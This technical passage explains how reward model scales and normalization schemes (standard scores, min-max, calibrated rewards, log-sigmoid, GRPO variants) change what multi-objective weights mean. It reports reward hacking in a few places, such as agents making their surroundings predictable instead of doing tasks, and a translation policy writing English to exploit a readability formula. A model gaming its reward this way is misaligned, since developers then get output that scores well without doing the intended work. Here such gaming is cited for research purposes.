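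Cleaning the data stretches the scale further. Wang, Zeng and colleagues gathered three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, and averaged the labels for the remaining pairs. Even a plain majority vote widens the learned gap. If each labeler picks the better response 70% of the time, the majority of three independent labelers picks it 78% of the time, and the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.29. A reward model trained on such majority votes has gaps at least 1.5 times as large as those of a model trained on single votes by the same people.

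Noise can also vary between pairs within one dataset. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models labelers who have little time. The log-odds of their choice equal the true difference in reward times an attention multiplier, plus a term for habits such as favoring the first response shown. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no such habits, the learned reward is the true reward rescaled by that multiplier. A quality that takes effort to check, such as factual accuracy, would then have a smaller scale than one that is obvious at a glance, such as tone.

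Uneven attention is a more serious problem because it can make the reward model rank responses incorrectly. In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labelers prefer the best response to each of the others about 60% of the time, but they prefer the middle one to the worst about 88% of the time because that difference is easy to spot. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the middle response first, and changing the weight cannot fix this. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models, contain more circular preferences than chance would produce. This is consistent with uneven attention but could have other causes.

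The loss function, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels, also affects the unit. Some developers require the preferred response to win by a margin m by replacing σ(r(A) − r(B)) with σ(r(A) − r(B) − m) when A is preferred. For a pair on which labelers split 73 to 27, the ordinary loss gives a reward gap of 1, and a margin of 1 raises it to 1.65. Adding a margin can improve performance. In a test on role-playing conversations in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, it raised the overall score of a Bradley-Terry model from 66.3 to 67.9.

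Wang, Zeng and colleagues used a scaled loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so one judgment of "much better" counts as much as three of "slightly better". Suppose that, across many similar pairs, half the labels favor A strongly and half favor B slightly. The ordinary loss gives a reward gap of zero, while the scaled loss gives 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. The scaled gap may be closer to what people care about, but it is no longer the log-odds of a choice.

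Training length affects a reward model's scale because a dataset often has only one final label per pair. A large network can learn to rank every training pair correctly, and after that, scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss. The loss for a pair is 0.127 at a reward gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, and it never reaches zero. No finite scale is optimal, so the scale depends on when the developer stops training and on regularization, which penalizes large parameters. If a pair had many labels, split 73 to 27, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1.

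Models that output ratings use a different unit. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model for images that learns from human scores tied to a written rubric, so its unit is a step on that rubric. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, researchers trained language models on comparisons but had them assign probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9, with the average rating as the reward. In one version, they used labels of good, normal and bad to guide the ratings into the bands 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. Choosing other bands would change the gaps between rewards. Two responses can differ by at most 8 points on this scale, while a Bradley-Terry gap has no limit. Responses crowded together near 9 may be far apart in log-odds, so a single multiplier converts poorly between the two scales.

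### Scales of public reward models

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, measured how scores differ across ten public reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and their variances from less than 0.001 to 12.0. The table shows five of the models, with variances converted to standard deviations.

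| Reward model | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.01 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.09 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.03 | below 0.04 |

The standard deviations, not the means, determine how much each model affects the ranking in a weighted sum. With equal weights, the first model would have roughly a hundred times as much influence on the ranking of these answers as the last. Models from the same developer don't share a scale either. The spreads of the two QRM models differ by a factor of seven, and Skywork's second version has less than a third of the spread of its first. These figures come from one prompt and one-token answers, most of which are nonsense, so the ratios could be quite different for realistic responses.

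Six video reward models show a similar pattern in *RewardVerse* (2026), which compares them on a shared test set after converting their outputs to a range of 1 to 5. Two models put most videos near the bottom of the range and two put many near the top. Only one spread its scores broadly, and their average and distribution still differed from those of human ratings.

Reward model benchmarks give developers no reason to remove these differences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly tests whether a model gives the correct response the highest reward out of four, which depends only on the ranking. One part of the benchmark also checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones, but multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply both quantities by ten and leave the score unchanged. The QRM model with a standard deviation of 0.44 ranked second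 on the original leaderboard, and the Skywork model with 3.46 ranked fifth.

### Are log-odds a common unit?

Bradley-Terry reward models arguably do share a unit. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whether the labelers were judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

Reward gaps in two models share a unit if both models reproduce the true choice probabilities. Both developers must have used the ordinary loss, without margins or scaling, and had enough labels per pair, or enough regularization, to avoid inflated gaps. They must also have combined votes into labels the same way, since a 73% chance of winning one person's vote differs from a 73% chance of winning a majority of three.

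Even then, the shared unit describes choices. It also describes differences in quality only if the noise is logistic, τ is the same for every pair, and labelers judge both qualities equally reliably. The last condition is hard to meet, because people probably don't judge an answer's politeness and the safety of its medical advice equally reliably.

Even if all these conditions hold, the log-odds measure how reliably people can tell which response has more of a quality, not how much they care about it. If one answer says "please" and the other doesn't, 99% of labelers might call the first more polite, which gives a gap of 4.6. If the second answer is slightly safer, 70% might call it safer, which gives a gap of 0.85. With equal weights, the "please" then counts more than five times as much as the safety advantage. Few users would agree with that weighting, even though both reward models are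 correct.

A small gap in log-odds can also have several causes. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those where the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In both cases, labelers pick each response about half the time. He proves that different combinations of reward, attention and habit can predict exactly the same choices, so collecting more comparisons alone can't separate the three.

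Disagreement between people also makes reward gaps ambiguous. A 70% preference for one response may come from labelers who each choose it 70% of the time, or from a group in which 70% firmly prefer it and 30% firmly prefer the other. The reward gap is 0.85 in both cases, even though the difference between the responses could matter very little to the first group and a great deal to everyone in the second.

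To learn how much people care about one quality relative to another, a developer needs choices that trade one off against the other, such as a choice between a more helpful answer and a safer one. Weights fitted to these choices also include the conversion between the two reward models' units, so a different pair of models would need different weights to express the same preference.

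## What do weights mean after each kind of normalization?

Reward models have no common unit, so developers often convert their outputs to a chosen scale before applying the weights. Portfolio optimization has the same problem. Mausser, in *Normalization in Multi-Objective Optimization*, gives the example of an investor who cares equally about the variance of returns, which is near 0.01, and trading costs, which are near 10,000. For the two to have equal influence, the weight on variance must be a million times the weight on costs. Mausser calls an objective's stated importance its priority, and divides the priority by an ideal value of that objective to get the weight.

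Dividing by an ideal value makes sense for costs, where zero means zero. A Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero, so most schemes for reward models subtract one statistic, m, before dividing by another, s:

normalized reward = (r − m) / s

Subtracting m does not change how responses to a prompt compare when m is the same for all of them. Dividing by s turns a weight of w into an effective weight of w/s, so the weight's effect depends on s, which is computed from a reference sample of prompts and responses.

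### Standard scores and min-max scaling

Standard scoring subtracts the reference sample's mean from each reward and divides by the sample's standard deviation. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward in the sample and divides by the range, which is the highest reward minus the lowest. Both methods cancel any positive rescaling or constant shift of the whole reward, because the sample statistics change with it. For example, if a developer triples every reward and recomputes the statistics, the normalized rewards stay the same. A weight therefore applies to each standard deviation of reward under standard scoring, and to the full difference between the lowest and highest rewards in the sample under min-max scaling.

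The two schemes can give different results for the same trade. Suppose the reference sample has ten responses. On the first reward, five score 0 and five score 4. On the second, eight score 5, one scores 0 and one scores 10.

| Scheme | s for the first reward | s for the second reward | Points of the second reward that one point of the first is worth, at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scores | 2 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
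| Min-max scaling | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

Suppose both rewards have a weight of 1, and a change gains one point of the first reward but loses two points of the second. The change raises the total by 0.05 under min-max scaling (1/4 − 2/10) but lowers it by about 0.39 under standard scores (1/2 − 2/2.24). To reproduce the min-max trade-off with standard scores, the developer would need weights of about 0.69 on the first reward and 0.31 on the second.

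The disagreement arises because the second reward's range depends only on two unusual responses, while its standard deviation also depends on the eight identical ones. Similar disagreements occur outside machine learning. Mukhametzyanov's *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization* reports experiments in which rankings of options on several criteria depended so heavily on the normalization method that they couldn't be used to choose an option.

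Min-max scaling is also fragile because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. If the response that scored 10 had scored 5, the range of the second reward would be 5 and its effective weight would double. The trade would then lower the total by 0.15. Under standard scores, the same change would raise the effective weight by 49%.

The range also tends to grow with the size of the sample. For normally distributed rewards, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations in a sample of 10 and about 6.5 in a sample of 1,000. If a developer measured the helpfulness range on 1,000 responses and the harmlessness range on 10, equal weights would typically make harmlessness count about twice as much, even if the two rewards had identical distributions.

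A developer has to apply the weights after normalizing, whether by standard deviation or by range. If the developer multiplies a reward by its weight first, the standard deviation and the range change by the same factor, and the division cancels the weight. *RVPO* (2026) describes this effect for yes-or-no criteria with priority weights such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional.

### Choosing the reference sample

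Prompt-specific shifts cancel in a raw weighted sum, but they can change the standard deviation used for normalization. For example, two harmlessness models might agree on every gap between responses to the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. The first has the same average on every prompt, while the second's averages have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. Over a sample of many prompts, the first model's standard deviation is 1 and the second's is √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. Standard scores therefore give the second model less than a third of the first's effective weight, although the raw models would lead to identical policies. Subtracting each prompt's average before computing the standard deviation removes the problem.

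A developer could instead compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each prompt, which removes any shift or multiplier specific to a prompt. But a reward's effective weight is then higher on prompts where its scores differ less between responses. Suppose harmlessness rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on a question about drug doses and 0.05 on a question about cooking pasta. The effective weight of harmlessness is then 20 times as high on the pasta question. If rewards are in log-odds, a gap of 0.05 means that judges pick the safer pasta recipe 51% of the time. Normalizing by prompt gives that gap as much influence as a gap of 1 on the drug question, where judges pick the safer response 73% of the time. Many training algorithms normalize this way within each group of responses they generate.

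The effective weight also depends on which model wrote the responses. A model with safety training rarely writes anything dangerous, so its responses differ little in harmlessness, which gives harmlessness a small s and a high effective weight. Adding responses from a model without such training would increase s and lower the effective weight, even with the same reward model and stated weights.

### Ranks and win rates

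A rank ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, use a form of rank that they call the calibrated reward. It is the probability that a response outscores a random response z from the starting model to the same prompt, with ties counting as half:

C(y) = P(r(y) > r(z)) + ½ · P(r(y) = r(z))

Any increasing transformation of the reward leaves C unchanged, even if the transformation is nonlinear or differs between prompts. If ties are rare, the C values of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whichever reward model scored them. An objective's weight is therefore how much the combined score rises when a response moves from the bottom to the top of the starting model's responses to that prompt on that objective. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, one percentile of helpfulness counts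 as much as 2.33 percentiles of harmlessness.

The KL coefficient β also keeps a more stable meaning. With weights that sum to 1, the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most exp(1/β). That limit is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Balashankar and colleagues trained on one quality at a time. Policies trained with the calibrated reward beat the starting model at least as often as policies from standard methods did, and more often for helpfulness and harmlessness. The calibrated reward also reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors.

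In exchange, the developer gives up a constant exchange rate between the original rewards. Suppose the ten responses in the earlier example are the starting model's responses to one prompt. With a weight of 1 on each reward, gaining one point of the first for two of the second can now help, hurt or do nothing, depending on the response:

| Rewards before | Rewards after | Change in the first win rate | Change in the second win rate | Change in total |
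|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | 4, 8 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 2, 8 | 3, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 5 | 3, 3 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

An improvement counts only if it moves the response above others in the sample, so it counts most where many responses have similar rewards. If rewards are normally distributed, a small improvement counts about seven times as much at the average as at two standard deviations above it. Further improvement to a response that already ranks above the whole sample adds nothing.

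A variant in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) converts ranks within a training group to the matching points of a normal distribution. If there are no ties, the best of eight responses always scores 1.53, whether its original reward was slightly or much higher than the others.

### Subtracting a reference policy's average

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, normalize each reward against the starting model π₀ with a formula that includes the KL coefficient:

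N(r) = r − β · log(average of exp(r/β) over responses from π₀)

The average inside the logarithm is the sum Z from the formula for the best policy. Dividing N(r) by β therefore gives log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the best policy for that reward alone. If a response's normalized reward is zero, training on that reward would leave the response's probability unchanged.

The proof shows that, for each prompt, the ranges of any two normalized rewards overlap, which is a weaker result than the shared scale the paper describes. The ranges overlap because training can't raise or lower the probability of every response, so each range includes zero or extends to both sides of it.

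This normalization removes prompt-specific shifts but leaves the unit of reward unchanged. In the earlier three-response example, with equal starting probabilities and β at 1, the first reward's values of 4, 2.5 and 0 normalize to 0.88, −0.62 and −3.12. Tripled to 12, 7.5 and 0, they normalize to 1.09, −3.41 and −10.91. The gap between the first and last responses still grows from 4 to 12, so the weight still multiplies differences in the raw reward. For fixed weights, Wang, Gui and colleagues derive the same mixture of single-reward policies with normalized rewards as with unnormalized ones.

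The subtraction matters when the goal is instead to maximize whichever reward has the lowest average. If one reward is below the others for every response, perhaps only because of a shift, training optimizes only that reward. The normalization prevents this. The algorithm then computes the weights itself, as the ones that lead to the highest possible value of the lowest average.

These weights don't measure how important each objective is. In a test with policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, with β at 0.1, the algorithm gave the humor policy a weight close to zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues explain that the harmlessness policy already had a high humor reward, so it could replace the humor policy. The mixed policy still beat the starting model in 54% of decided comparisons on humor, compared with 46% on helpfulness.

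### The log-sigmoid method

The log-sigmoid method of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replaces each reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of the reference response. Besides giving diminishing returns, the transformation gives the sum of several rewards a specific meaning, which follows from a definition of the goal. Call a response good on some quality if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is p = σ(r − r_ref). Suppose the developer wants the starting model's responses, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the target policy is

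π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p(y)

Training on a reward u with a KL coefficient β of 1 produces π₀(y) · exp(u(y)), up to a constant factor. This matches π₀(y) · p(y) when u = log p, which is the log-sigmoid formula. Other values of β raise p to the power 1/β.

When there are two qualities, the developer wants responses that are good on both. If the two judgments of a response are independent, the probability that it is good on both is p₁p₂, and its logarithm is u₁ + u₂. Adding the transformed rewards therefore amounts to a logical AND.

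Adding raw rewards multiplies odds instead of probabilities. The earlier response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 tied with the one with 0.45 and 0.99 because each pair's odds multiply to 81. Their probabilities of being good on both qualities are 0.81 and 0.446, so the balanced response leads 1.8-fold after the transformation.

The independence assumption may fail. If judges who find an answer helpful also tend to find it harmless, the probability that both judgments are favorable is higher than the product of the two separate probabilities. The method also assumes that the rewards are true log-odds. Centering removes a constant shift in the rewards but doesn't correct their scale, so if overtraining has doubled the gaps between a reward model's scores, a true 70% chance of beating the reference enters the formula as 84%.

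In this scheme, a weight raises p to a power, so a weight of 2 on harmlessness gives the probability that a response passes two independent harmlessness judgments, but a weight of 0.7 has no such interpretation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues find no clear interpretation for weights here and set priorities through the reference rewards instead. A helpfulness weight of 0.6 worked best when they trained with raw rewards, so for the transformed rewards they raised the helpfulness reference from the median of the starting model's rewards to the 75th percentile.

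Raising a reward's reference has an effect like raising its weight, but the size of the effect depends on how well the response scores. Suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the helpfulness reference, at the 75th percentile, is about 0.7 above the median. For a response at the median on both rewards, the slope of the curve is 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. One unit of helpfulness is then worth 1.34 units of harmlessness, as with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. For a response two units above both medians, it is worth 1.8 units. For a very poor response, both slopes are close to 1, so the choice of reference hardly matters.

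Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend rewards with an upper and a lower bound, and use the probability p = σ(r − r_ref) instead of its logarithm. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is highest at the reference and falls on both sides. Slightly improving a very poor response therefore adds little reward, whereas the log-sigmoid curve rewards such improvements most. Summing the probabilities also loses the logical AND, because the sum is the expected number of qualities on which the response beats its reference.

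### Weights as requests for reward levels

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, use the weights without training on a weighted sum. They score the responses in a dataset, convert the rewards to standard scores and write these numbers into the prompts. They then train a language model to produce each response from its prompt, so the model learns what a response with given rewards looks like. To serve a user, the system has to convert the weights into a target for each reward:

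target = lowest reward + z · (highest reward − lowest reward)

Here z sets the requested reward as a fraction of the range between the lowest and highest rewards in the training data. The simplest rule sets z equal to the weight. Yang and colleagues derive alternatives by finding the fractions that would maximize the weighted sum on a front of an assumed shape. If the front is a quarter circle, z is each weight divided by the length of the weight vector. If the front is a square, every reward can reach its maximum at once, so the weights have no effect. To give them one, they request the maximum for any weight of at least 1/N, where N is the number of rewards, and otherwise set z to N times the weight.

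| Weights | Targets if z equals the weight | Targets for a quarter circle | Targets with the 1/N rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% | 71%, 71% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 70%, 30% | 92%, 39% | 100%, 60% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 90%, 10% | 99%, 11% | 100%, 20% |

Under the 1/N rule, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the target for the second reward and leaves the target for the first unchanged. The ratio of the weights is no longer an exchange rate, because the trade-off depends on what the model does when it can't meet both targets. In tests on dialogue and summarization, the quarter-circle rule and the 1/N rule produced similar fronts, and both did better than setting z equal to the weight.

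Rescaling a reward doesn't change the targets, since the standard scores stay the same, but outliers can change them. If standard scores in the training data run from −3 to 2, a request for 60% of the range sets a target of 0. Adding a single response with a score of 4 would raise the target to 1.2.

### Does normalization move the front or the selected point?

With fixed values of m and s and no KL penalty, normalization changes which trade-off a given weight selects, but not the set of trade-offs a developer can reach. Every weight vector on the normalized rewards corresponds to some weight vector on the raw ones, so trying all possible weights produces the same front.

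With a KL penalty, normalization also changes how far the policy moves. In the ten-response example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become effective weights that sum to 0.47 under standard scores and 0.175 under min-max scaling. A KL coefficient of 1 then acts like a coefficient of 2.1 under standard scores, or 5.7 under min-max scaling, on raw rewards whose weights sum to 1. If a developer compares the two schemes at the same coefficient, one front may lie further out only because its effective penalty was weaker.

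In practice, developers try only a few weight vectors, so a shift in the selected points can look like a change in the front. On the earlier quarter-circle front of radius 10, weights on the first reward from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 select nine points that cover 86% of the arc. If the first reward is multiplied by 20, the same weights select only points where its original value is at least 9.1, and these cover about a quarter of the arc. *Function-transformation methods for multi-objective optimization* also reports that some transformations make it harder to get a diverse spread of points by varying the weights.

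Curved transformations can do more than reweight the raw rewards, because no weights on those rewards reproduce them exactly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on the raw rewards and compared the best results with the sum of log-sigmoid rewards. The transformed sum won more often, and its responses had more balanced rewards. However, a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, which is very close to what the log-sigmoid method optimizes.

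Lee and colleagues compared two normalization schemes in October 2026, while training their model that reads the weights from the prompt. An adversary chooses which weight vectors to practice. It starts from a uniform distribution over weight vectors and shifts it toward those that the current policy serves worst. Without normalization, the reward with the largest numbers would dominate this choice. The adversary therefore scores each response j relative to the others in its batch, separately for each reward:

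score of j = average over the other responses k of σ(τ · (r(j) − r(k)))

The constant τ sets the sharpness of the comparison. When τ is large, the score becomes a rank. When τ times the gaps is small, the score is nearly linear in the raw reward, with slope about τ/4, so differences in scale between the rewards remain.

The researchers replaced this score with min-max scaling and trained again on two pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and humor with helpfulness. The two methods produced similar fronts, averaged over five runs. Varying τ from 0.5 to 5 also changed the fronts little. For harmlessness and helpfulness, moderate values of τ spaced the points somewhat more evenly across the weights than the largest value did.

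This result provides little evidence about normalizing the rewards that a policy optimizes, because the policy trained on the raw weighted sum in every version. The normalized scores affected only which weight vectors were used, so a weight of 0.7 kept the same meaning in raw units. The main benefit of the batch-relative score was that the developers didn't need to know each reward's range in advance.

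Normalization can't create a trade-off that isn't present in the responses. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented an earlier method that rescales each reward to roughly 0 to 1, generates two responses, and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted sum. In their setup, the Pareto front stayed collapsed despite the rescaling. They suggest that the starting model's responses differed too little on the two qualities for the weights to change which response won. In a summarization task where the two rewards ranked responses almost independently, their own system gave nearly identical summaries at every weight.

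Hypervolume, a common measure of a front's quality, is the area or volume of outcomes that the front matches or beats. It doesn't depend on which weights produced which point, so it can't be used to tell whether a weight's meaning has changed. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add an ordering score in *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark about dividing a simulated city's resources, to test whether outcomes follow the stated preferences. One of their agents improved hypervolume substantially but followed the preferences for individual objectives less well.

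Under both standard scores and min-max scaling, raising the helpfulness weight never lowers the best policy's average helpfulness. Both schemes would therefore pass a test of order, but they can still set different exchange rates between the rewards. In the ten-response example, a point of the first reward is worth more than twice as much of the second under one scheme as under the other.

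## Does normalizing during policy training preserve the requested weights?

A developer who normalizes rewards before training can fix the mean and standard deviation once, so the effective weights never change. Many training algorithms normalize again during training, using statistics from the policy's latest responses, which differ between prompts and change as the policy improves. Whether this preserves the requested weights depends on whether the algorithm normalizes each reward before adding them together or normalizes their sum.

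### How GRPO works

The dispute over this order concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that developers often use to train reasoning models. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. A reward model or a program, such as a checker for math answers, scores each response.
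3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Larger advantages have more effect, up to a limit on how far a probability should move in one step. Developers can also add a KL penalty.

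Suppose three of four answers to a math problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

### Adding first or normalizing first

With two rewards, the algorithm can add up the weighted rewards and normalize the total. Write m₁ and m₂ for the group means and s_total for the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The advantage is then

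A = [w₁(r₁ − m₁) + w₂(r₂ − m₂)] / s_total

Alternatively, it can normalize each reward with its own standard deviation and then add:

A = w₁(r₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(r₂ − m₂)/s₂

The table compares the two on a group of four responses, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted 0.5 each. In this group, the standard deviation is 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage when normalizing the total | Advantage when normalizing each reward |
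|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1.18 | −1 |

Response 2 leads response 3 by two units of helpfulness and trails it by ten units of harmlessness. When the algorithm normalizes the total, it divides both differences by the same number, so one unit of helpfulness is still worth one unit of harmlessness and response 3 is far ahead. When it normalizes each reward separately, the effective weights are 0.5/1 and 0.5/5, or 0.83 and 0.17 when rescaled to sum to 1. One unit of helpfulness is then worth five units of harmlessness, and the two responses tie.

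Normalizing the total therefore keeps the requested exchange rate, but it lets the reward with the larger spread dominate the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure this dominance by the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If the rewards are independent, the correlation is

wᵢsᵢ / s_total

In the example, s_total is 2.55, so the correlations are 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness. Helpfulness therefore accounts for 4% (0.20²) of the variation in the advantages and harmlessness for 96% (0.98²). When the algorithm normalizes each reward, both correlations are 0.71. With K independent, normalized rewards and equal weights, each correlation is 1/√K, whatever the original scales.

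*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the advantage from a normalized total as a sum of standardized rewards, in which reward i has weight wᵢsᵢ/s_total, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and s_total is that of the total. It follows that normalizing the total preserves the weights on raw rewards but changes those on standardized rewards, while normalizing each reward preserves the weights on standardized rewards but changes those on raw ones.

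### When a weight cancels out

Normalizing the total preserves the ratio of the weights within a group, but the ratio only matters if more than one reward varies there. Suppose a task is so hard that every response fails. The task reward is then the same for all of them, and only a small bonus b, with weight λ, varies. Its mean is m_b and its standard deviation is s_b, so the advantage is

λ(b − m_b) / (λs_b) = (b − m_b) / s_b

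In these groups, normalization cancels the weight λ, so lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 to keep the bonus from interfering with the task has no effect.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) encountered this problem when training language models to complete simulated household tasks. The agent earned 10 points for success and could also earn a small reward for predicting what it would observe next. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward, the trained agents completed 1%, 0% and 1% of tasks, respectively. In the collapsed runs, agents learned to make their surroundings easy to predict instead of doing the task. Removing only the normalization step that divides by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of training without the prediction reward.

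The same amplification can help a reward that would otherwise have too little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model used the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time without the division by the standard deviation. Both versions have the same exchange rate within a group, so the difference must come from the size of the updates. This may be because the division strengthened the format signal in groups where correctness barely varied.

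Different divisors can also change the trade-off between prompts. Suppose a phrasing habit adds one unit of helpfulness to answers about cooking but removes two units of harmlessness from equally common answers about medicine. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the habit lowers the average weighted sum. But if the weighted sums have a standard deviation of 0.5 among cooking answers and 4 among medical ones, the habit gains 1 in advantage on cooking and loses only 0.25 on medicine, so training will tend to reinforce it. The Dr. GRPO variant skips the division, which avoids this distortion but makes the update depend on the rewards' overall scale.

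### How effective weights drift during training

Normalizing each reward separately creates a different problem, because a reward's standard deviation changes as the policy learns. For a pass-fail reward, such as whether code runs without errors, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy passes. The table shows the effective weights when a developer requests 0.5 for each reward and the other reward's standard deviation stays at 0.5.

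| Pass rate | Standard deviation of the pass-fail reward | Effective weight on the pass-fail reward | Effective weight on the other reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The effective weight on passing rises as the pass rate approaches 100%, when the policy has little room left to improve. At a pass rate of 99%, one extra pass is worth five times as much of the other reward as at 50%.

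These figures assume a large group. In a group of 16, a single failure gives a standard deviation of 0.24, and if no response fails, the reward has no effect. The effective weight in groups that contain a failure can therefore rise to only about twice its value at an even split. In a group of four, it can rise by at most 15%. Continuous scores have no such minimum standard deviation, because they can get closer together while still differing slightly.

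Small differences are also more likely to be noise. Suppose the random error in a reward model's scores has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true differences between responses have a standard deviation of 1. Error then makes up 0.25% of the variance. If training shrinks the standard deviation of the true differences to 0.05, error makes up half of the variance, and dividing by the standard deviation stretches these scores to the same spread as before. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that the lower bound on the noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

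Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, counteract the drift by lowering a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. They multiply each weight by (1 − f)^γ, where f is the fraction of the reward's range that the policy has reached and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ at 1, a format reward at 99% of its maximum keeps 1% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 50% keeps half. In 12 of 15 comparisons on math tests, correctness was higher than with GDPO, which normalizes each reward without this correction. Each result came from a single training run. The researchers deliberately give up a constant exchange rate between rewards, because the requested weights are only starting values that the method adjusts as the policy progresses.

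If each reward is normalized separately without such a correction, the final trade-off depends on how much each reward varies across the final policy's own responses. A developer can't work out that trade-off from the requested weights before training.

### MO-GRPO's experiments

Ichihara and colleagues recommend normalizing each reward, and their algorithm, MO-GRPO, does so with equal weights. They first compared it with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a simulated choice among 50 slot machines. Each machine had a hidden average value, which three rewards measured with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. To make the first two rewards conflict, they also subtracted a tenth of the first, noisiest reward from the second. MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner, while the other two algorithms learned slowly or failed to improve the less noisy rewards.

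All three rewards are highest on average for the same machine, even after the subtraction, so any positive weights would select it. The experiment shows that normalizing each reward separately can stop noise in one from masking the others, but it does not test whether the algorithm follows a requested trade-off.

Their translation experiments do involve a trade-off. The researchers trained models to translate English to Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with the starting model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

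| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

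MO-GRPO produced better translations, but GRPO achieved the higher sum of raw rewards with both models, which is the objective that equal weights specify in raw units. With GRPO, Llama lost 0.05 points of accuracy and gained 0.23 of readability, a net improvement when a point of each counts equally. Part of the readability gain came from writing in English, which the Japanese readability formula scored as very easy to read. GRPO followed the weights, but the result was poor because the readability reward had a loophole and the researchers didn't want a raw point of readability to count as much as a raw point of accuracy.

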